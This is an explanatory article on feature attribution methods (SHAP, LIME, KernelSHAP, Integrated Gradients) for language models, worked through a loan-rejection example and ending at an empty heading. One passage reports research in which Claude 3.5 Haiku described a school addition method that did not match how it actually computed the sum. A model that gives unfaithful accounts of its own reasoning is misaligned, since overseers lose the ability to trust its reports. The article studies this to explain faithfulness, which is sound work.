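# Feature attribution methods for explaining the outputs of generative language models

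## What it means to explain an output by its inputs

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input a number for how much it raised or lowered that output. The output might be a credit model's estimate of an applicant's risk of default. SHAP and LIME are the best-known methods. They belong to explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI outputs understandable to the people who rely on them or are affected by them.

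People wanted such explanations before today's models existed. MYCIN, a 1970s research program for diagnosing blood infections, could list the hand-written rules that led to a diagnosis. A neural network has no such rules. It turns input into output through millions or billions of multiplications, which nobody can follow from start to finish. This is a practical problem in lending. As *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) points out, a declined applicant in most jurisdictions has a right to hear the reason, and the supervisor has an interest in whether the stated reason is the real one.

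### Features, scores and baselines

A feature is a part of the input that can receive a score. For a model that works on tables, the features are usually the columns: income, debt, years in the current job. For a language model they are stretches of the prompt, the text that the user supplies, and the analyst can cut that text into single words, sentences or whole documents. (Researchers who study the inside of neural networks use "feature" for patterns of activity in there, which is a different thing.)

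A feature's attribution score is the number assigned to it. *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) gives an example in which a bank's model rejects a loan application. SHAP assigns −0.35 to the applicant's credit score of 580, −0.25 to an annual income of $28,000, −0.15 to $10,000 of existing debt and +0.10 to the length of employment. The length of employment slightly favored approval, and the other three features counted against it.

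To interpret the −0.35, a reader needs to know which score it is part of and what it is compared with. The target score is the single number that the analyst has chosen to explain. A credit model might output a probability of default, which makes the choice easy. For generated text, the analyst has to construct the number, for instance from the probability of one particular word.

The baseline is whatever stands in for a feature when the analyst treats it as absent. In a table it is often an average value, and in a text it can be a blank, a special mask token or some replacement wording. The choice of baseline can reverse a result. For example, suppose a bank's average loan applicant has a credit score of 600 and its average successful applicant has 700. A score of 650 counts in favour of the loan when compared with the average applicant, but against it when compared with the average successful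 applicant. Both results are valid, so a reader needs to know the baseline to interpret either one.

These are all local explanations, which explain a single output. Global explanations describe a model's general behaviour, such as which columns matter most on average across the applications in a dataset. A feature can matter a great deal on average but have no effect on one applicant's result, so a global ranking is a poor explanation of an individual case.

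Attribution scores are also post hoc explanations, meaning that an analyst computes them for a finished model. The alternative is a model simple enough to read directly, such as a short decision tree or a linear regression with a handful of coefficients. Molnar, in *Methods Overview*, a chapter of a book on interpretable machine learning, would call only the very simplest of these models entirely interpretable. If a regression has hundreds of coefficients, a reader can still inspect each one but can no longer grasp the whole model. Lenders could use readable models but mostly don't want to because, according to *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, more complex ones predict so much better. This choice hardly arises for language models, since no model simple enough for a person to read through writes comparable text.

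### How a language model produces text

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. In the blog post *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, Molnar splits the question "Is this the Krusty Krab?" into eight tokens, because "Krusty" and "Krab" are two tokens each. According to the post, OpenAI's GPT-5 has a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens.

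Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe the writing of an answer as a loop. Software cuts the prompt into tokens and replaces each one with a list of numbers that the network can compute with. The network then puts out a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Logits can be any real numbers, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities, which are positive and add up to one:

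$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

Here $u_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The textbook chapter *Large Language Models* uses the opening "So long and thanks for" as an example, with a toy vocabulary of four words. The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

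Researchers usually work with the logarithm of the probability, called the log-probability. It is zero for a token that is certain to come next and more negative for less likely tokens. The probability of 0.44 for "all" corresponds to a log-probability of −0.82. After Molnar's question about the Krusty Krab, the most likely next token is "No", with a log-probability of −1.02, which is a probability of about 36%.

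The system then has to pick a token. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely one, which makes the text generic and repetitive, so most systems use sampling, which draws a token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides every logit by the temperature before applying softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the four probabilities above become 0.59, 0.32, 0.07 and 0.02, so "all" is drawn more often. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can lead to different answers on different runs. A local explanation therefore applies to the answer produced on one run, and another run might have needed a different explanation.

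Suppose the draw yields "all". The software appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer version, where "the" now has a probability of 0.77 of coming next. The loop continues until the model produces a special token that marks the end. The text the model has written so far is called the generated prefix, and it serves as input to the next step just like the user's words. A credit model that returns one number does not take its own output as input. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) argues that because each written token is both an output and an input, the request to explain "the output" splits into several questions.

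The loop also gives a probability for a whole answer. If $x$ is the prompt and $y_1, \ldots, y_T$ are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the answer is the product of the probabilities at each step, so its log-probability is a sum:

$$\log p(y_{1:T} \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the text generated before step $t$. For the two-word continuation "all the", the log-probabilities sum to −0.82 − 0.26 = −1.08, which corresponds to a probability of about 34%. This sum gives a single target score for an answer of any length.

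Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they give an answer. The model generates the trace in the same token-by-token loop as the answer, and the trace becomes part of the prefix from which the model produces the answer.

An agent is a language model that can act by calling other programs, such as a search engine, a calculator or a company's database. The model writes a command, and the software around it runs the command and adds the result to the text that the model continues from. One task may take many such rounds.

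### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation can convince its reader and still be wrong about the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) therefore distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output.

Simple addition shows the difference between a plausible explanation and a faithful one. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model runs several computations in parallel, including one that roughly estimates the total and another that works out the last digit exactly, and these two combine to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1. That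 explanation is plausible but unfaithful. Few people would offer or expect the faithful one. Anthropic's technique captures only a fraction of the model's computation, but here it captured enough to contradict the model's own description.

A convincing but false explanation of a model's output can do harm in medicine, though not in arithmetic. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) describes a hypothetical model that predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy and cites blood counts and serotonin levels, when its prediction actually depends on the day of the week of the appointment. A doctor finds nothing wrong with the explanation and accepts the prediction. A less convincing explanation would have been safer, since it might have led the doctor to take a second look.

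The doctor cannot fix this by reading more carefully. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who knew how the model reached its output would not need the explanation. Readers instead judge whether the explanation matches their own idea of a good reason, which is plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg also advise treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation simplifies, so it will depart from the model's real process somewhere, and it is more useful to ask whether it is faithful enough for a given model, task and kind of input.

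*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) adds utility, which is whether an explanation helps its user do something, such as decide when to rely on the model. An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlighting would give them no true information about which words the model had relied on.

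### Four questions about one rejected loan

Suppose a bank gives a language model a short loan application and asks for a recommendation. The application has three sentences:

- Sentence A: "The applicant missed two payments last year."
- Sentence B: "Last year, two instalments went unpaid."
- Sentence C: "The applicant rents a flat."

The model recommends rejection. The features are the three sentences, and a natural target score is the log-probability of the word "Reject" at the start of the answer. If the model gives that word a probability of 0.90, the target score is about −0.11. Sentence B paraphrases sentence A, so the information about the missed payments remains if an analyst deletes either one. Sentence C is a weaker reason to refuse a loan, though a model may well have learned an association between renting and default from its training data.

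The example is simpler than real lending, but plausible. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025), researchers had language models assess credit risk from written prompts and briefly justify their assessments, then checked those justifications against SHAP scores.

"Why did it reject?" sounds like one question. Here it could be any of these:

- Which sentence mattered? This is the question that attribution scores address, and the repetition already makes it awkward. Sentence A may look unimportant because deleting it alone changes little, and the same goes for B, even if the missed payments were the whole basis of the recommendation.
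- What would have changed the result? An answer to this is a counterfactual explanation, which *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) describes as the minimal change needed to flip a decision. Perhaps the model would have recommended approval without A and B together, or perhaps only if the application had also mentioned a guarantor. Molnar considers counterfactuals a better basis than SHAP or LIME for justifying a single decision, because they report the model's own predictions on altered inputs, whereas attribution scores are estimates built on top of those predictions.
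- What reasoning did the model follow? A list of three scores has no steps in it. A reasoning trace does, and it might run from the missed payments to a high risk of default to a rejection. Whether those steps produced the recommendation is a question of faithfulness, and the trace could leave out sentence C even if C had tipped the balance.
- What role did the model have in the final decision? A loan officer may have read the recommendation and overruled or confirmed it, or the bank may have sent the rejection out automatically. EU law gives some people a right to an explanation that covers this role, as *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) notes for credit scoring. No score for A, B or C can supply it, because the answer lies in the bank's procedures and not in the model.

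## How LIME and SHAP compute their scores

LIME and SHAP are perturbation methods. They remove or change parts of the input, run the model again on each altered version, and compute scores from the differences in output. They need no access to the model's internals. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) sorts 26 methods of this general type by three choices: how to remove a feature, which output to track, and how to turn the results into one score per feature. The rejected loan application is small enough to show by hand how much the third choice matters.

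### Eight versions of one application

Sentences A and B of the application both report the missed payments, and sentence C reports that the applicant rents. An analyst can keep or delete each sentence, which makes eight versions. The analyst runs the model on each version and records the probability $p$ of "Reject".

The target score here is the log-odds of "Reject", $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, because log-odds have no upper limit and contributions can keep adding up. A log-probability cannot rise above zero, so it flattens out as $p$ approaches 1.

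Let $v(S)$ be the log-odds when only the sentences in the set $S$ remain, minus the log-odds when all three are gone. Suppose the model gives these values:

| Sentences kept | $v$ | Probability of "Reject" |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.3% |
| C | 2 | 2% |
| A | 6 | 55% |
| B | 6 | 55% |
| A and B | 6 | 55% |
| A and C | 8 | 90% |
| B and C | 8 | 90% |
| A, B and C | 8 | 90% |

One mention of the missed payments is worth 6 and a second mention adds nothing. Renting adds 2 whatever else is there.

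The simplest way to score the sentences is to delete one at a time from the full application. Deleting only A or only B leaves the value at 8, so each scores 0. Deleting only C lowers the value from 8 to 6, so C scores 2. A reader who saw only these scores would conclude that the bank's model had turned the applicant down for renting and not for the missed payments.

The arithmetic is correct, and deleting A alone would change nothing. But the scores add up to 2, while the whole application raised the log-odds by 8, and the method doesn't account for the other 6.

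### Shapley values

Game theorists had already studied a similar problem, which is how to fairly divide what several players earn together when each could have earned a different amount in a smaller group. Lloyd Shapley's 1953 solution was part of his doctoral work at Princeton, according to the lecture notes *The Shapley Value* (Narahari, 2012). When the solution is applied to a model, the features are the players, the target score is the earnings, and a set of features present together is called a coalition.

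The difficulty is that a player's contribution depends on who is already there. Sentence A adds 6 to an empty application and 0 to one that contains B. Shapley's answer is to let the players arrive one at a time, record what each adds on arrival, and average over every possible order of arrival. Three sentences can arrive in six orders:

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
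| A, B, C | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| C, A, B | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Whichever of A and B arrives first gets the 6. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each ends up with 3.

The usual formula groups together the orders in which the same features precede feature $i$:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

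Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ features, and the sum runs over every coalition $S$ that lacks feature $i$. The bracket is what $i$ adds to that coalition, and the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ in a random order. For sentence A, the fraction is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for B or C alone, and 1/3 for B and C together. The sum is 6/3 + 0/6 + 6/6 + 0/3 = 3, as in the table.

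Averaging over orders may look like one reasonable compromise among many. The argument for it is that no other rule has all four of the following properties, which theorists call axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to $v(N)$, the value of the full input. This is completeness under its game-theory name. In the example, 3 + 3 + 2 = 8, so the explanation accounts for the entire rise in the log-odds.
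- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every coalition get the same score. A and B are interchangeable to the model, so a method that favoured the one that comes first in the text would break this rule.
- Null player: a feature that never changes the target score, whatever else is present, gets zero.
- Additivity: if a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, each feature's score is the sum of its scores for those two models. Many credit models add up the outputs of hundreds of decision trees, so an analyst can explain each tree separately and add the results.

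Shapley himself used three axioms, because one of his, the carrier axiom, combines efficiency with the null-player property.

The proof that only one rule satisfies the axioms starts with simple games, in which a certain group of players earns 1 if all its members are present and nothing otherwise. In these games, the axioms require that players outside the group get zero and that the members split the 1 equally. Every other game is a sum of multiples of these simple ones, so additivity determines its scores too. The loan example is 6 times the game for A, plus 6 times the game for B, plus 2 times the game for C, minus 6 times the game for A and B together. The last term cancels the double counting of the missed payments. A and B share it equally, so each gets 6 − 3 = 3.

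The axioms determine how to divide $v$, but the analyst still has to define $v$ by choosing the target score and deciding what it means for a feature to be absent.

Researchers were using Shapley's idea to explain predictions before SHAP existed. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point to earlier work by Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who also sampled coalitions to save computation. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced the name SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, and showed that several existing methods, LIME among them, produce explanations of the same form:

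$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i z_i$$

Each $z_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent, so $g$ is a constant plus the scores of the present features. Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions within this class. The scores must add up to the model's output, an absent feature must score zero, and the scores must be consistent: if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much to every coalition as before, its score must not fall.

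### LIME fits a simple model near one input

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, came out a year before SHAP and has no game theory in it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, began from the idea that a model can be far too complicated to describe as a whole and still behave simply close to one input, much as a curved line looks straight from close up. LIME therefore fits a surrogate model, usually a linear one, to the complex model's behaviour in that neighbourhood. The coefficients of the surrogate are the attribution scores. In symbols, the explanation of input $x$ is

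$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the model to be explained and $G$ is a family of simple models. The term $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ near $x$, the function $\pi_x$ defines "near", and $\Omega$ penalizes complexity.

For text, the software first describes each version of the input as a row of ones and zeros, one per word, so that 0 means a deleted word. It then creates perturbed samples. For each sample it draws at random how many words to keep, and then which ones. The complex model scores every sample. Samples that resemble the original text count for more in the fit, according to a proximity kernel:

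$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

$D$ is a distance, for text the cosine distance, which grows as more words go missing. The width $\sigma$ determines how fast the weight falls off with distance. The software then looks for the linear model with the smallest weighted squared error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2$$

To keep the explanation short, Ribeiro and colleagues allow only $K$ words to have a nonzero score. Finding the best $K$ words exactly would take too long, so they select the words with Lasso, a standard selection technique, and then set their scores with an ordinary least-squares fit.

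LIME's best-known demonstration used a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on posts outside its training data. For one post, LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words from the message headers that have nothing to do with either subject. The researchers could check this explanation against the training data, where "Posting" appeared in 22% of the examples, 99% of them in the atheism group. The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset that the accuracy figure did not reveal.

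Ribeiro and colleagues also describe cases that LIME cannot handle. If a model classifies photographs as "retro" because of their sepia tint, no list of image regions can express the reason. If the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, no linear surrogate will approximate it well. An analyst can detect the second problem by measuring how well the surrogate predicts the model's outputs on the perturbed samples.

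The loan application has this second problem in miniature, because the effect of A depends on whether B is present. Suppose the analyst fits a linear surrogate to all eight versions, counts each one equally and leaves out the complexity penalty. The best fit is

$$g = 1.5 + 3z_A + 3z_B + 2z_C$$

The scores of 3, 3 and 2 match the Shapley values, but the surrogate's predictions are off by 1.5 for every version. It predicts 9.5 for the full application, where the model gives 8, and 1.5 for the empty one, where the model gives 0.

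A kernel changes the scores as well as the errors. With cosine distance, and counting the empty text as distance 1, a width of $\sigma = 0.5$ gives about 1.9 for A, 1.9 for B and 1.7 for C. Narrowing the width to 0.25 gives 0.7, 0.7 and 2.1, so renting now comes out on top. As the width shrinks towards zero, only the full application and the three versions with one sentence missing still matter. The surrogate then passes through those four points exactly:

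$$g = 6 + 2z_C$$

These are the same scores of 0, 0 and 2 that come from deleting one sentence at a time. The surrogate now predicts 6 for an empty application, which is badly wrong, but the empty application is too far from the original to receive any weight in the fit.

The width is a setting in the software, and theory gives little help in choosing it. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) treats it as the method's main free parameter. For tabular models, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) shows that changing the width can turn a positive score negative, and recommends large widths to avoid this. With a very large width, though, every sample counts equally, so LIME no longer gives the local explanation it is used for.

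### KernelSHAP is the same regression with different weights

LIME fits a weighted linear model to the outputs for different coalitions. Lundberg and Lee asked whether some choice of weights would make the coefficients come out as Shapley values. There is one, and the resulting method is KernelSHAP. It drops the complexity penalty and gives a coalition of $|z|$ features out of $n$ the weight

$$\pi(z) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|z|}\,|z|\,(n-|z|)}$$

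The formula divides by zero for the empty and full coalitions, so their weights are infinite. The fitted line must therefore exactly match the model's output on the empty and full inputs, which guarantees completeness. Software either builds these two conditions into the equations or uses a very large weight instead. *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for Shapley values, suggests a weight of one million.

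With ten features, KernelSHAP gives each coalition of one or nine features a weight of 0.1 and each coalition of five about 0.0014, which is 70 times smaller. A feature's effect is clearest when it is added to an empty input or removed from a full one. KernelSHAP weights nearly empty and nearly full inputs equally, while LIME's kernel favours nearly full inputs and gives almost no weight to nearly empty ones.

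In the loan example, the formula gives 1/3 for every coalition of one or two sentences. The middle six versions therefore count equally, just as in the even fit, and the only difference is that the line has to pass through 0 and 8. The result is

$$g = 3z_A + 3z_B + 2z_C$$

with the correct total of 8. The table puts the methods side by side.

| Method | A | B | C | Surrogate's value for the full application (true value 8) |
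|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete one sentence at a time | 0 | 0 | 2 | no surrogate |
| Linear fit, equal weights | 3 | 3 | 2 | 9.5 |
| LIME kernel, $\sigma = 0.5$ | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 8.7 |
| LIME kernel, $\sigma = 0.25$ | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 8.2 |
| LIME kernel, width near zero | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Shapley values (KernelSHAP) | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |

The even fit matches the Shapley values only because the example is so small. Its coefficients are Banzhaf values, also from game theory, which average what a feature adds over all coalitions of the other features, weighted equally, instead of over all orders of arrival. *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games* (2016) credits the proof to Hammer and Holzman. Suppose the application had another sentence repeating the missed payments. Each of the three mentions would have a Shapley value of 2, for a total of 6, but a Banzhaf value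 of 1.5, for a total of 4.5. The Banzhaf values are lower because a mention adds something only when the other two are absent, which is true in a quarter of the coalitions.

The rows of the table all describe the same model and application, but they differ because each method measures something different. Deleting one sentence at a time shows what would happen if only that sentence were missing, which is useful to a loan officer who has found that one sentence is wrong. Shapley values divide the whole difference in the model's output between an empty application and the full one among the sentences, which is closer to what a declined applicant wants to know. LIME gives the slopes of the best linear approximation to the model over a neighbourhood whose size the analyst picks.

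Even the Shapley values don't show that A and B overlap. The eight values of $v$ contain this information, but a list with one number per sentence can't show it. Another model could treat A and B as separate facts worth 3 each, so that deleting A lowered the log-odds by 3, and still have the same scores of 3, 3 and 2. Some extensions of the Shapley value also score pairs of features, but this makes the explanation much longer.

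In their study with human participants, Lundberg and Lee described a sickness score that is 5 for a patient with either fever or cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. For a patient with both symptoms, the Shapley value of each is 1. But removing either symptom would raise the score from 2 to 5, so the one-at-a-time score of each is −3. In this and a second task, the credit that participants assigned agreed much better with SHAP than with the competing methods. This is evidence that SHAP scores are plausible, but not that they are faithful.

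### What it means to remove a feature

In the loan example, removing a sentence meant deleting it. A credit model that expects a number in every column has no equivalent of deletion, so something has to take the place of the missing number. There are three common ways to fill the gap. Write $x_S$ for the features that stay and $\bar S$ for the ones that go:

- A fixed baseline: $f(x_S, b_{\bar S})$. The analyst picks replacement values $b$, such as zeros or averages, and runs the model once.
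- Interventional removal: $\mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$. The software draws the missing values from other people's records, paying no attention to the values that stay, and averages the outputs.
- Conditional removal: $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$. The software draws the missing values only from cases that fit the values that stay, and averages the outputs.

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values by conditional removal, then approximate it in two steps. Because conditional removal is hard to compute, they first assume that the features are independent of one another, which turns it into interventional removal. If the model is also linear, its average output equals its output on the average input, so a fixed baseline is enough. The usual KernelSHAP software uses interventional removal by default, so it doesn't compute SHAP values as originally defined unless the features are independent.

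The difference is large when features are strongly related. Suppose a credit model uses an applicant's monthly income but ignores a column for annual income. The applicant's low income raises the model's score by 4 above the average. Under interventional removal, monthly income gets the full 4 and annual income gets 0. Under conditional removal, monthly income can be worked out from annual income, so either column alone raises the expected score by 4. The two columns are then in the same position as sentences A and B, so each gets 2, even though the model doesn't use annual income.

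Defenders of interventional removal regard this as a plain error. Critics object that if the model did use both columns, interventional removal would test it on applicants who earn $2,000 a month and $150,000 a year. No such people exist or appear in the training data, so the model's output for them may be meaningless. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend interventional removal for almost every purpose, because they think conditional removal confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional removal for managing risk, because it avoids impossible inputs.

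In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice between interventional and conditional scores depends on the purpose. They describe interventional scores as true to the model, because they credit only features the model uses, and conditional scores as true to the data, because they also reflect correlations between features. In one of their examples, a linear model predicted five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, so its interventional score was zero, but its conditional score was nonzero because it is correlated with the inputs. Chen and colleagues suggest that if a lender leaves a protected characteristic out of its model but other inputs stand in for it, a conditional score can reveal this.

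They then tested each version on a task meant to suit it. For loans, they trained a model to predict default on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, set up to ten of them to the average one after another, and watched the predicted risk. It fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result is close to guaranteed, however. For a linear model with coefficients $\beta_i$ and feature averages $\mu_i$, the interventional score is

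$$\phi_i = \beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$$

which is exactly how much the log-odds drop when feature $i$ moves to its average. The experiment confirms that the scores describe the model. It doesn't show that real applicants could change one feature and leave the others as they were.

In a biology example, Chen and colleagues used real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. Conditional scores recovered more of those 40 genes than interventional scores did, because the model had picked out a few genes from each correlated group and the conditional scores spread the credit over the rest. But interventional scores worked about as well with a different kind of model that spreads its coefficients over correlated genes. Training that model took seconds, while calculating the conditional scores took six hours.

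For a declined applicant, the argument for interventional removal is stronger, because the question is about the bank's model and not about borrowers in general. The impossible inputs are still a drawback. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes the choice as still debated. Anyone who publishes SHAP scores should at least state which version they computed.

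The same choice arises with text. Deleting a sentence is a fixed baseline, with empty text as the replacement. Replacing it with a random sentence from another application is interventional, and may make the application contradict itself. Having a language model write a sentence that fits the rest is conditional. If the analyst replaces A this way and keeps B, which states that two instalments went unpaid, the new sentence may well mention the missed payments again. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* gives a milder example, in which the analyst swaps one place name for another. The sentence still reads well, but the score measures the effect of naming the original place rather than another, whereas deletion would have measured the effect of naming a place at all.

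### Why exact values are expensive

The Shapley formula needs the value of every coalition. Each feature can be present or absent, so $n$ features have $2^n$ coalitions. Three sentences required eight runs of the model, but twenty would require about a million, and thirty more than a billion. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at around 20 features. Interventional and conditional removal require even more runs, because they average over many runs to get the value of a single coalition.

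Sampling is the general way to approximate Shapley values. The simplest scheme adds the features one by one in a random order and records how much each one changes the model's output. Each feature's average change over many random orders is an unbiased estimate that approaches its true Shapley value. The typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders, so halving it takes four times as many orders. For a document of 50 sentences, with each sentence treated as a feature, 100 random orders take roughly 5,000 model runs.

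KernelSHAP draws coalitions instead of orders, picks those with higher weights more often, and solves the regression on the sample. To measure the error in the results, Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, ran the method 250 times on one prediction from a model trained on census data. They found that almost all of the error was random variation between runs rather than systematic bias. They also found an improvement that adds little computation, which is to run the opposite coalition each time the software draws one. In the loan example, drawing A alone would also bring in B and C together.

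KernelSHAP uses a heuristic to sample coalitions, as *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) points out. The paper proposes sampling each coalition according to its influence on the regression, which gives mathematical guarantees of accuracy. Apart from the empty and full coalitions, every coalition size is then sampled equally often, whereas KernelSHAP favours very small and very large coalitions.

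The TreeSHAP algorithm computes scores for decision trees without sampling. A tree sends each input through a series of yes-or-no tests until it reaches an end point, called a leaf, that holds a number. When a test involves a removed feature, TreeSHAP follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that went that way. This is a rough form of conditional removal, and an interventional version also exists. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) explains how the algorithm avoids going through the coalitions one by one. Only the few features tested on the way to a leaf affect whether an input gets there, so the algorithm can track what proportion of the coalitions of each size reach each leaf. Additivity then lets it sum the results over all the trees.

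For $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves and depth $D$, the running time of Tree SHAP grows as $TLD^2$. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) gives $TLM2^M$ for the direct method with $M$ features. For 100 trees with 64 leaves, a depth of 6 and 30 features, Tree SHAP takes about 230,000 steps and the direct method takes about 200 trillion. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) introduced an algorithm that removes one of the two factors of $D$.

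Language models have no such tree structure, so an analyst who treats one as a black box has to go back to sampling. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* estimates that Shapley values for a single output token take at least a couple of hundred calls to the model, and the number rises with prompt length. Grouping tokens into sentences or paragraphs reduces the number of features but makes the scores coarser. An analyst with access to the network's internals can also use gradients, as the Integrated Gradients method does, and avoid most of the extra runs.

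## Scores from gradients and attention

Analysts who have a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can calculate, without deleting anything, how fast the target score would change as each part of the input changes slightly. This rate of change is called the gradient. If an input has a gradient of 3, raising it by 0.01 raises the target score by about 0.03. One backward pass, which works through the network from the output to the input, gives the gradients for all inputs.

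A word can't be changed by a tiny amount, so gradient methods for language models compute gradients with respect to each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the network. If the embedding has 2,000 numbers, the token has 2,000 gradients. The overall size of this list of gradients can serve as a single score for the token, which shows how sensitive the model is to the token but not in which direction. A common alternative, Input × Gradient, multiplies each gradient by the matching number in the embedding and adds up the products, so scores can also be negative.

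### When the gradient is zero

A gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of the input. In the loan example, one mention of the missed payments raises the log-odds of "Reject" by 6 and a second mention adds nothing. Suppose the analyst could fade sentences A and B in gradually, from 0 for absent to 1 for present, and the model behaved like this:

$$f(a,b) = 6\min(1,\; a+b)$$

With both sentences present, $a+b$ is 2, but the function stops rising once $a+b$ reaches 1. Fading either sentence slightly doesn't change the output, so both gradients are zero. Deleting one sentence at a time gave the same misleading result.

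Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, averages the gradients along a straight path from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the path runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so both sentences fade in together. Over the first half of the path each has a gradient of 6, and over the second half each has a gradient of 0. The average is 3, so A and B score 3 each. The total of 6 is the whole difference between the baseline and the input, as completeness requires:

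$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x')$$

In practice, software replaces the integral with an average over separate points on the path, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are enough. Completeness provides a check, because a large gap between the two sides suggests that the software used too few points. (This check is unreliable for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network, as Nguyen found.)

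The scores of 3 and 3 are also the Shapley values, but the two methods don't always give the same scores. They differ for the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients gives the first input the full 1, because it is the smaller input all along the path. Shapley values give each input 0.5, because neither can raise the minimum alone. Both sets of scores satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues regard the choice between the methods as somewhat subjective. They did claim that Integrated Gradients was the only method to satisfy certain axioms, but other researchers found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four sets of axioms, each of which only Integrated Gradients satisfies within a class of methods.

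### Points that correspond to no word

For an image, the path from a black baseline passes through dimmer versions of the same picture, but text has no equivalent. The usual baseline for text sets every embedding to zeros, so halfway along the path each token's embedding is half its original value and matches no word in the vocabulary. The model never saw such inputs in training, so its gradients on them may have little to do with how it handles real text.

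Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that the zero embedding is not a valid text input, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero is a reasonable stand-in for "unimportant". This argument applies to the start of the path and doesn't help much with the points in between.

Two variants change the path. Discretized Integrated Gradients (Sanyal and Ren, 2021) replaces the straight line with a series of points close to the embeddings of real words. Sequential Integrated Gradients (Enguehard, 2023) moves one word at a time and leaves the rest of the text intact. As a side effect, the scores within one word's embedding add up to the effect of replacing that word alone, by the completeness identity. If the analyst moved one whole sentence at a time, A and B would both score zero again.

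### Passing relevance back through the network

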